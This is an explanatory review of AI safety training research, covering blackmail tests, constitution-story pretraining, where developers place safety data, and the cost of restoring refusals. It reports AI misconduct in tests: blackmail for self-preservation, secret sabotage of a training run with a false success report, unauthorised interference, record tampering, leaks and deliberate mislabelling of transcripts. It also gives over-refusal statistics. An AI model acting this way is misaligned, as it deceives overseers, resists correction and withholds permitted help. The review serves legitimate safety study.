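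The researchers then tried to change what the model falls back on. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, then gave it ordinary chat training. It took fewer harmful actions than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar scenarios.

Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents were written as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. These figures come from a single test and a different starting model, so they don't show that documents work less well than advice. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with documents alone. Many of these stories simply showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly,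 and the researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter.

Two outside studies tested the same general idea, with mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the data, cut the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. The benefit remained after SFT and preference training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. However, the tests were multiple-choice questions, which don't measure how a model acts when it has tools.

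OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used documents from that study to train a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount of text about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. Their average results across several tests in which they acted as agents did not differ significantly.

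On OpenAI's version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. The two companies' results agree on blackmail, but OpenAI's give little reason to expect the same benefit in agents generally. Anthropic used different documents and followed them with other safety training, which may explain why it saw more improvement.

Neither result shows that stories about evil AI caused the original blackmail, but Anthropic said on social media that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical blog post, argues that this claim goes beyond the evidence. The model could have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as an employee who fears being fired, or it could have picked up a weak drive for power during reinforcement learning. Training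 on many positive stories might correct the behavior in either case.

OpenAI's data give some support to the objection. On every chat test, including blackmail, the copy trained on stories of bad AIs behaved at least as well as the one trained on no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about AI behaviour may help by making questions of good and bad behaviour more prominent to the model. Pretraining probably shapes what models do under pressure, but the narrower claim about evil AI remains unproven.

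### Did the gains survive later training?

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether safety improvements last through later training, using four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT, mostly on harmless tasks such as maths and coding. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution. Of these, one then had the same ordinary SFT, one had SFT on harmlessness, and one had SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the versions that behaved better before it still behaved better afterwards.

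Behaviour continued to improve during reinforcement learning, even in the version without documents, which the researchers take as evidence against both faulty rewards and spillover. But all the training environments targeted harmlessness. The result counts against faulty safety rewards, but it is weak evidence against spillover from rewards for coding or maths, because the run didn't include any. It also can't show that the gains would survive a long period of capability training.

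OpenAI's experiment is more informative about spillover, because it used rewards for maths and coding without any safety training. Behaviour improved on most of the tests as this training went on, so it did no general damage, but blackmail was the exception. Spillover therefore can't be ruled out for blackmail, which is the behaviour Anthropic was trying to explain.

Anthropic has used these methods in every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, and those models do much better on the staged tests. That suggests the gains can persist through full-scale training, but the company improved many other parts of its safety training over the same period.

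Some kinds of capability training may still lead to misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the broader misbehaviour that can follow from learning to reward hack.

### Why chat data helped with tool use

Training on the advice data, which had no tool calls, almost eliminated harmful actions in tests that depended on tool calls. So even if Claude 4's safety training lacked tool use, fixing it may not require safety examples with tools.

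The missing tools were probably only part of the gap. In the original safety environments, the model mainly had to recognise a bad request from a user, while in the staged tests there is no bad request and the model has to judge its own plan. The advice data had a different format from the tests but dealt with the same kind of judgement, since its users were tempted to reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight.

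This is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't vary subject and format separately. They could do so by adding tools to the advice data, or by writing equally thoughtful advice about unrelated ethical questions. The inference would fit with the finding that text refusals carry over only partly to tool calls, since chat data can cover a new setting but examples of refusing users may be the wrong chat data for that.

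*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) provides some evidence that the ethical content is what matters. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice chats and stories based on Claude's constitution, and made a second set the same way from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethics. They then trained small add-ons for open models on each set and tested them mainly on Qwen3.5-4B.

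Training on the constitution data almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in tests where the model had access to email. It also made the model harder to jailbreak, although the training contained no harmful requests. The control data made the model easier to jailbreak. Both datasets used the advice format and Claude's writing style, so these can't explain the improvement.

The most effective add-ons, which subtracted the effect of the control data, also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered scores for coding and tool use. Lowet's work extends the result to other companies' models, but it is not a fully independent replication because Lowet did it through Anthropic's fellowship programme. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios also improved behaviour outside the areas used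 for training (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*).

### How much a perfect score is worth

Anthropic says that every Claude model starting with Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score needs a large caveat because it and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that the company trained on near copies of the test, and both often recognised when they were being tested.

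Anthropic declined to report full results for an expanded set of these tests, according to Haiku 4.5's system card (the safety document published with the model), as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model's responses had often included remarks about recognising the scenarios, so Anthropic didn't trust the model's behaviour to be representative. Fortune (2025) reported similar remarks in about 13% of Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment.

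Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested affected its results. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. That rate is still low, but the original 0% overstated how safe the model was.

Anthropic pretrained the models in its main experiments before it published the scenarios, so those experiments are less exposed to one form of this problem. Newer models may know the scenarios from their training data. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the published blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times on four models from three companies and found no harmful actions. It suggests that developers' training now covers these scenarios, and that a real test would need harder and less public ones.

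### New failures in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for such scenarios in July 2026. They tested 14 models from six developers, using an auditing model to simulate the people and systems around each one. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each of three kinds of misconduct.

| Model | Interfered with a training run | Tampered with financial records | Leaked confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
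| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

In the first scenario, researchers plan to train a model in a way that the AI assistant believes will remove its ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs. In one, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. The Claude models also interfered without permission, but told the team.

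In the second scenario, the founder of a failing company asks for help with paperwork that hides a $35,000 payment to himself. This is closer to an ordinary harmful request with tools, and most of the Claude models did better than the other companies' models. The results aren't a reliable ranking of the models, though, because the researchers refined each scenario against particular models. They used Opus 4.5 for much of their work on the fraud scenario, which would tend to raise that model's figure.

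The third scenario is about a misleading safety claim at an AI company. Opus 4.5 itself never leaked the data in the 20 counted runs. In another run, the simulated company's systems blocked an email from Opus 4.5 to outside auditors. The model then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a private channel shared with researchers at other AI companies.

A fourth experiment found a problem mainly in Claude models. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether an AI had followed its instructions in 18 transcripts. The AI had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would be used for this instead, Opus 4.8 gave the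 wrong label in 3.3% of calls.

When given the option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls. It did better with a stricter definition of compliance, labelling 92.2% of the transcripts correctly. GPT-5.5 had mislabelled only 11.1% under the original instructions, but the comparison favours other companies' models because the transcripts involved subjects to which Claude models tend to object strongly.

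In the interference and mislabelling cases, the models act on a moral objection, whereas in the original blackmail they acted to protect themselves or reach an assigned goal. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to raise concerns or decline when it has such an objection. Training a model to reason about ethics could help it recognise that it should do this, or could make it more willing to act on its own judgement. Lynch and colleagues didn't compare models with and without that training, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

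## Where do developers place safety data among the capability stages?

Developers have put safety training before reasoning training, after it and alongside it, and they don't agree on which is best. In 2026, several began training separate models for different skills and merging them at the end. The published amounts of safety data are small. The AI company Reflection, which reports more detail than most, used safety examples for 1.6% of one model's supervised fine-tuning data and 5% of its reinforcement learning tasks.

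Sorting the pipelines takes some guesswork because many reports describe a stage as RLHF, "general RL" or "human alignment" without specifying whether it included harmful requests. Safety data would normally go in such a stage, but the stage could also consist entirely of harmless chat.

### Before, after or alongside reasoning

Tülu 3 is a clear example of safety training coming first. The model learns to refuse during SFT, and its training ends with RLVR on maths and checkable instructions. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) extends this approach by training one skill at a time. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation, lists the stages for the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model as SFT, RLHF, then reinforcement learning for instruction following, maths, code and software repair. The four capability stages therefore come after RLHF, the only stage that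 rewards human preferences.

Nvidia's researchers defend this order by arguing that reinforcement learning resists catastrophic forgetting, so a later stage rarely harms earlier skills and may improve them. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. found similar results for general abilities. But a maths stage that leaves coding scores intact can still weaken refusals, and Tülu 3's safety score slipped during RLVR.

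*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without RLHF. The developers chose RLVR because a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so they didn't need a learned reward model and avoided its errors. A program can't usually check whether a refusal was right, so any refusals Mellum2 has must come from earlier training stages.

Even when safety data comes first in post-training, the model may already have trained on plenty of worked reasoning. *Olmo 3* describes adding reasoning traces and instruction data to midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. In one test, this raised the base model's maths score from 43.1 to 48.7.

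Many open reasoning models use the opposite order. DeepSeek-R1's explicit safety training came in its last 400 steps, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models followed a similar recipe. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists their stages as SFT on long reasoning traces, reasoning RL, "thinking mode fusion" (which combines answering with and without a trace), and general RL. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the reasoning RL used only 3,995 problems, and 170 steps raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

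The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the 32- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models follow R1's training recipe. The smaller ones were distilled from stronger models. The Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues found less safe with thinking on had at most 8 billion parameters, so the order of the training stages could have affected them only through their teacher models.

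There is only weak evidence for commentators' claim that Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 also followed the reasoning-first order. Kimi K2's developers describe a joint reinforcement learning stage, and the commentators inferred GLM-4.5's order from the order of sections in its report. *GLM-4.5* (2025) explains that its agent training focused on web search and coding because a program can check every action or answer in those tasks. These checks test only whether the agent succeeded, so a harmful search can pass them.

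Nvidia put preference training last in another model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLVR on many kinds of task at once, then a software engineering stage, then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and conversation. Software engineering has its own stage because its attempts take so long to generate that they would hold up the other tasks. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) also leaves chat and general behaviour to the last of four reinforcement learning stages. By the time of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's researchers had concluded that the best order depends on the model. They also acknowledged that skills can interfere with each other, for example when strict instruction following conflicts with human preferences.

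Few developers seem to mix safety data into every stage. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that comes fairly close. Each reinforcement learning stage combined instruction following, human preferences and tool use, and the later stages added safety. The developers had found that training one skill alone led the model to exploit that skill's reward and get worse at behaviours the stage didn't include. So between stages they looked for the model's weakest behaviours, wrote new data for them and changed the mix.

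*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek merged "reasoning, agent, and human alignment training into one RL stage" to balance performance across different skills and avoid the catastrophic forgetting that often comes with training in several stages. But a joint stage protects refusals only if the training data includes harmful requests.

| Model | Order of post-training | Place of preference or safety training |
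|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, preference training, RLVR | Before RLVR |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | SFT, RLHF, four stages of capability RL | Before most capability RL |
| Mellum2 | SFT, RLVR | No RLHF |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning RL, SFT, mixed RL | Mainly the last 400 steps |
| Qwen3, largest models | Reasoning SFT, reasoning RL, fusion, general RL | Last stage |
| Nemotron 3 Super | RLVR, software RL, RLHF | Last main RL stage |
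| ZAYA1-8B | SFT, three reasoning stages, behavioural RL | Last stage |
| A.X K2 | Several RL stages, each with mixed aims | Preferences throughout, safety later |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | SFT on specialists' outputs, one joint RL stage | Alongside reasoning and tool use |

### Separate teachers, merged at the end

DeepSeek dropped the joint stage in its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then combining them by on-policy distillation. In this method the student model writes a response, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

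loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher *i*. DeepSeek now says that this avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed reinforcement learning, the method it had recommended a few months earlier for avoiding forgetting.

Reflection used two teachers to train Beam, its first open model. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), both started from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher learned coding, maths, search and other tool use, while the alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Safety training therefore runs in parallel with the main capability training. For each response the student model writes, the system picks one teacher at random, with odds that depend on the kind of task.

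Those odds matter a lot for safety coverage. Suppose the student gets a harmful request that involves tools and refuses with probability 0.6. The alignment teacher would refuse with probability 0.95 and the agentic teacher with probability 0.5. If these are the only two possible responses, the distance to the alignment teacher is

KL = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.05) ≈ 0.56,

and the distance to the agentic teacher is about 0.02. Learning only from the alignment teacher would move the student toward 0.95, and learning only from the agentic teacher would make it refuse less than it does now. If each teacher handled half of these requests, the loss would be lowest at a refusal probability of about 0.81. A developer could therefore train an excellent safety teacher and still end up with a gap if harmful tool requests went to the wrong one.

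Reflection's safety training did include agent tasks, with dangerous tool calls and hidden malicious instructions, so the alignment teacher at least had matching examples.

### Teaching safety inside the reasoning trace

A developer also has to decide what the safety examples should look like, since short refusals leave the reasoning trace uncovered. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, was designed for this problem. It works roughly like this:

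1. A reasoning model receives a request together with a written safety policy, and writes several traces and answers that apply the policy.
2. A judge model removes the poor ones, such as those that help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.
3. The developer deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining traces and answers.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that knows the policy scoring new responses.

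The third step matters most because the prompt omits the policy, so the model can reproduce the trace only by learning to recall the relevant principles itself. OpenAI's version hides the trace from the judge in the fourth step, so making the reasoning look harmless doesn't raise the reward. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 did score the trace.

Reflection follows this method with some changes. After the judge filters the traces, a second model rewrites them so that they read as general reasoning about safety, without reciting the policy. The researchers also built the data in rounds, each time training a model, finding prompts that made it help with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and adding those prompts to the next round's data.

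Some of Beam's training conversations also contain harmful responses in earlier turns, but the model trains only on the last turn, where it stops and refuses. This prepares it for attacks in which someone supplies the start of a compliant response and asks the model to continue.

*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) uses a related approach for models that read both text and images. Stronger models answer the safety prompts following a written constitution. The model in training then rewrites those answers in its own style, and the researchers select a set of rewrites whose lengths roughly match the model's usual range. For general prompts, the model writes the answers itself. This approach fits the evidence that training a model to copy unfamiliar text causes more forgetting than training it on its own outputs.

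### How much safety data goes into the mix

Safety examples make up 1.62% of the examples in the alignment teacher's SFT data but only 0.18% of the tokens, so the average safety example is about a ninth as long as the average example. If training gives every token equal weight, safety examples have much less influence than they would if each example counted equally. CoCoNot, one kind of safety data, made up a similarly small share of Olmo 3's instruct data, about 0.5%.

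*Beam Model Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning in which safety tasks have a fixed weight of 5%, with five harmful tasks for each harmless one. A batch of 1,000 tasks would include about 42 harmful and 8 harmless safety tasks. Although few of the safety tasks are harmless, most of the other 950 tasks presumably are, so training would still penalize a model that refused everything. The report describes this mix only for the alignment teacher, so the safety share across all of Beam's training is probably lower.

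Other researchers use very different proportions. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with about a tenth of the harmless ones taken from OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound alarming but are fine to answer. That experiment was only about safety, so its training data didn't need to include maths and coding.

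Safety training without harmless prompts quickly makes models refuse harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned five models on only refusals. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

Adding helpful examples fixed much of this, but the right proportion varied by model. When refusals made up 30% of the mix, the model ALLaM refused 94.7% of harmful requests and 28.1% of harmless ones. At 5%, those rates fell to 92.4% and 17.7%. Another model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful requests, also at 5%. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training, which the researchers didn't fully equalise. Still, a proportion that works for one model is not a safe default for another.

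Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are especially useful because they stop the model from refusing over a single word. Lambert and colleagues found that such examples helped prevent over-refusal in Tülu 3, and Reflection's safety data also includes them.

### Different rewards for different prompts

A joint stage needs several kinds of reward. For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's developers used automatic checks of the result, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a judge model scored each response against criteria written for that prompt. The developers also found that different skills benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that maths can do better with a weak penalty or none. A developer could likewise keep a stronger KL penalty for harmful requests.

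Under Reflection's safety reward, the model passes if it answers a harmless request, or if it refuses a harmful one or steers the conversation somewhere safe. Classifying the responses is difficult, so the judge gets extra information. For a jailbreak, it gets the plain request behind the trick, which helps when the attack uses an encoding. For an agent task, it gets the unsafe action that the model is supposed to avoid.

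The researchers drop tasks that the model already handles reliably after SFT. This saves computing time, but the model could then stop refusing requests it used to refuse reliably, as the models in Shen and colleagues' study lost skills they had already mastered. Keeping a few of these refusal tasks in the training data would at least let the training correct any that the model starts to fail.

In Beam, the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then partly reversed both changes, lowering refusals by 4.4% and raising compliance by 9.9%. If each figure is relative to the stage before, the final model refused harmful requests about 3.5% more often than after SFT and complied with harmless ones about 1.6% less often. That is a modest gain for a whole stage of safety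 training, although SFT had already taught the model a good deal about safety.

Model size also mattered. In an early version, increasing the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms and lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

The same report gives an example of how a matching reward can protect one type of refusal, the "I don't know" that Shi and colleagues saw disappear during RLVR. In about 3% of Beam's alignment tasks, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining to answer 0.5. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

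Before this training, more reasoning made the model overconfident. At a high reasoning setting, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions it had declined at a low setting. After the training, this fell to 12%. These questions tested knowledge rather than the handling of harmful requests, but the result suggests that a small amount of well-matched data can stop longer reasoning from undoing a refusal.

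### Replaying old data

Replay means bringing data from an earlier stage back into a later one. *GLM-5* (2026) uses a version of this as its final stage, because training for one aim after another had gradually worn down earlier abilities. The developers take the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and draw prompts from the data those teachers trained on. For each token the student writes, the advantage is

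A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

When the old checkpoint gives a token a higher probability than the student does, the token gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely again. If the old checkpoint was good at refusing harmful requests, and the replayed prompts included some, this could restore refusals too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a similar use of distillation to recover lost benchmark scores. Both reports mainly discuss the method's effect on capabilities.

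Developers also replay ordinary text. *Yuvion VL* (2026) describes a content moderation and safety model whose SFT data includes high-quality material from continued pretraining, to preserve the model's knowledge. This kind of replay doesn't specifically preserve refusals, so a developer that reports using replay hasn't necessarily replayed any safety data.

Replay has limits when the new reward discourages refusing. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Each training step also included 16 harmless requests. Replacing those with 16 questions from the models' earlier training on a constitution, along with the reward from that training, did not reduce harmful answers any further.

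### What the reports leave out

The level of detail is very uneven. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives exact counts for its agent training, including 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 coding tasks. Its description of post-training gives no count for "human alignment", and its six specialised domains cover maths, programming, logic and three kinds of agent work. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't mention a safety specialist when it describes how DeepSeek trained and merged the teacher models. DeepSeek may well have trained both models on harmful requests, but outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether any involved tools. FAR.AI found that V4-Pro is easy to jailbreak, which could be due to too little safety data, the wrong kind of data, or the loss of safety training in the merger.

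ZAYA1's developers list the types of data in their SFT mix, including chat, maths and tool use, but say they don't report details of individual datasets. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had learned any refusals that its three later reasoning stages could weaken.

Percentages alone are also a poor way to compare pipelines, because 5% of a short run may be less safety training than 1% of a long one, and developers differ in what they count as a safety example. A.X K2's safety group, for instance, includes data about the model's identity. A proper comparison would require the number of harmful requests in each stage, how many of them used reasoning or tools, and the rates of refusal and over-refusal before and after.

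### Should safety training come early or late?

The case for early safety training rests on how reinforcement learning may affect a model's goals. Some commentators fear that a model could settle on goals while it spends thousands of steps learning to get the right result by any means that works, and that later safety training would then change its behavior but not its goals. They also worry that a model that already relies on its reasoning trace when developers begin to reward harmless answers might learn to hide harmful reasoning, even if nobody scores the trace directly.

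One objection to early safety training is that its effects can wear off. Rewards for capability are often imperfect and sometimes encourage cheating, so a model that started out well-behaved could learn to misbehave. If RLVR comes last, the last changes to the model also come from rewards that don't account for human values. Others doubt that models such as Qwen3 could protect a goal from training, because they don't expect these models to be good enough at strategic reasoning without a reasoning trace.

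Reflection's researchers offer a more measurable way to think about this. They model how common a behaviour becomes during GRPO with

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π).

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)). The constant κη reflects the training set-up, and *g* is how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, in standard deviations. The behaviour becomes more common if *g* is positive, becomes less common if *g* is negative, and stays about as common as it was if *g* is near zero.

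The term π(1 − π) is a good reason to start safety data early. It is about 0.02 if a model refuses 2% of the harmful requests in training and 0.25 if it refuses half of them, so under the same reward the log-odds of refusing change about 13 times as fast in the second case. Late reinforcement learning therefore works much better when SFT has already taught the model to refuse fairly often. The sign of *g* is an equally good reason to continue safety data in later stages, because an early gain in refusals will shrink once a reward favours complying.

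A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. A simpler method, based on the best of several attempts, reached 0.46. The researchers also used the behaviour equation to forecast whether particular unwanted behaviours would become more or less common. But that equation applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it can't predict how maths training changes responses to harmful requests that never appear in the mix. It also can't measure a hidden goal.

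Some early training survives a short period of harmless reinforcement learning. In a control experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers gave models already trained on character and values 60 more steps, with harmless prompts in place of the harmful maths problems. Harmful answers to plainly worded requests stayed low. When the researchers disguised the requests as maths, harmful answers rose, but only to about the level of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b before any such training. However, 60 steps is far less than the weeks of reinforcement learning used to train a model like Beam, and refusals had already begun to weaken on the disguised requests.

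## Can safety be restored after reasoning training, and at what cost?

Developers can usually make a reasoning model refuse most harmful requests by training it on about 1,000 safety examples. In the first study to measure how this safety training affects reasoning, the most damaging version erased everything the model had gained from reasoning training. Later versions, with better examples or gentler training, mostly lowered reasoning scores by a few points or not at all. Over-refusal is now often a bigger problem than lost reasoning ability, and several of the main results don't include it.

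Most of these studies repair DeepSeek's distilled models. Only the largest of these models had safety tuning before learning to reason, so the "repair" teaches the others to refuse for the first time.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested teaching a model to reason first and to refuse afterwards. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from a Qwen2.5 instruct model, and fine-tuned two copies on 1,000 harmful requests each. They trained one copy on SafeChain, whose examples reason at length before refusing, and the other on DirectRefusal, in which every reasoning trace is the sentence "I should not answer this question!"

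The table shows the unsafe rate on 1,000 requests from BeaverTails and accuracy on three reasoning tests, all in percent.

| Model | Unsafe | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| Repaired with SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
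| Repaired with DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |

Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy the "safety tax". It was 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal, which left the model worse at reasoning than the instruct model it came from. With SafeChain, the unsafe rate was still nearly twice its original level.

The results were similar in two other 32-billion-parameter models, where DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled model by only one point, but it lowered the score of the other model, LIMO, by eight points without making it any safer.

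DirectRefusal probably reduces reasoning performance more because it trains the model to stop thinking early. Its reasoning traces are all one sentence long, and the repair data included no harmless questions to show the model when it should still reason at length. The model may then reason too briefly on a maths problem or refuse to answer it. *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that smaller models fully fine-tuned on the same data often refused programming tasks. A refused task scores zero even if the model could have solved it, so part of the measured drop may come from over-refusal rather than lost ability.

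### Better safety examples

Jiang and colleagues released SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 examples, in 2025. They found that models distilled from R1 were much less safe than the models they started from, and that suppressing the reasoning trace could make answers safer. They also reported that training on SafeChain improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues' results contradict this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect a flaw in the coding tests. The test software began each answer with a fixed line that pushed models to start writing code immediately, which put the unrepaired reasoning model at a disadvantage.

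SafeChain may improve safety so little because of how its developers chose its examples. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as sampling five responses to each request and keeping the request only if all five were safe. If a model responds safely with probability *p*, the request is kept with probability p⁵, which is 77% when *p* is 0.95 but only 3% when *p* is 0.5. The procedure therefore discards most of the requests that the model often answers unsafely.

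SafeChain can make a fairly safe model less safe. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) were much more selective in *STAR-1*. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant safety policy for each request and had it reason about the request, much as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a range of topics and sources.

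Across five distilled models, training on STAR-1 raised the average share of safe responses from 54.0% to 94.0% and lowered average reasoning accuracy by 1.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.0 points of accuracy, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.3.

Those averages leave out over-refusal. In a separate test on XSTest, two STAR-1 models wrongly refused about 31% of the time. Adding harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones cut this to about 22%, but lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%. Fu and colleagues also found heavy over-refusal in a STAR-1 model.

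Wang and colleagues also removed the reasoning traces from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone. The share of safe responses fell from 90.3% to 54.1% in the smallest distilled model and from 94.6% to 89.5% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary instruct models, however, became safer without the traces. Safety examples seem to work best when they have the same form as the model's usual responses.

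Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, used 15,000 examples, made by telling DeepSeek-R1 to refuse whenever it detected a clear risk and keeping only its explicit refusals. The models' overall averages barely changed, in line with the claim in the paper's title that this works "without compromising reasoning capability", but those averages include TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which every model improved. Without it, the average fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points at four of the five model sizes and rose by 1.2 points at the fifth.

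That is still a small loss, but the over-refusal is much worse. The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts after the repair, up from 8.4%. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. One repaired model refused a prompt asking how best to "execute a risky plan". The paper describes the increase as slight, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers, and suggests that the lack of harmless training examples may be the cause.

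### Which kinds of safety data work?

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of safety data on the same four models. Each set had 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, most of them disguised with jailbreaks, and 100 harmless examples. The researchers tested the models on 50 harmful requests, both as written and with two kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over the four models.

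| Reasoning in the safety examples | Unsafe | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| R1's own reasoning | 40.8 | 64.0 | 1.9 |
| R1 with the RealSafe instruction | 11.5 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| R1 with a stricter instruction | 5.7 | 62.7 | 7.5 |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 6.8 | 63.7 | 6.9 |
| Checklist of harm categories | 4.2 | 64.1 | 9.4 |
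| None | 31.5 | 56.0 | 4.8 |

R1's own safe responses worked poorly as training data, even after a safety classifier had filtered them, mainly because of a pattern the researchers call weak vacillation. Traces with this pattern contain a refusal of the harmful request but waver over its packaging, such as whether to play the character that a jailbreak asks for. Filtering raised the share of examples with this pattern from 33% to 66%, because nothing in them is openly harmful. Removing every other risky pattern from the data didn't improve the unsafe rate, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%.

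Short reasoning traces and checklists worked about as well as long reasoning for restoring safety, presumably because deciding whether to help with a crime takes less reasoning than solving a competition maths problem.

Leaving out the reasoning entirely had inconsistent effects across models. The smallest model kept its reasoning ability but became no safer. Qwen3-14B became very safe, but its programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9% while its maths scores barely changed. In the 32-billion-parameter model, maths scores fell but programming scores didn't. This pattern looks more like a model sometimes skipping its reasoning than a general loss of ability, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

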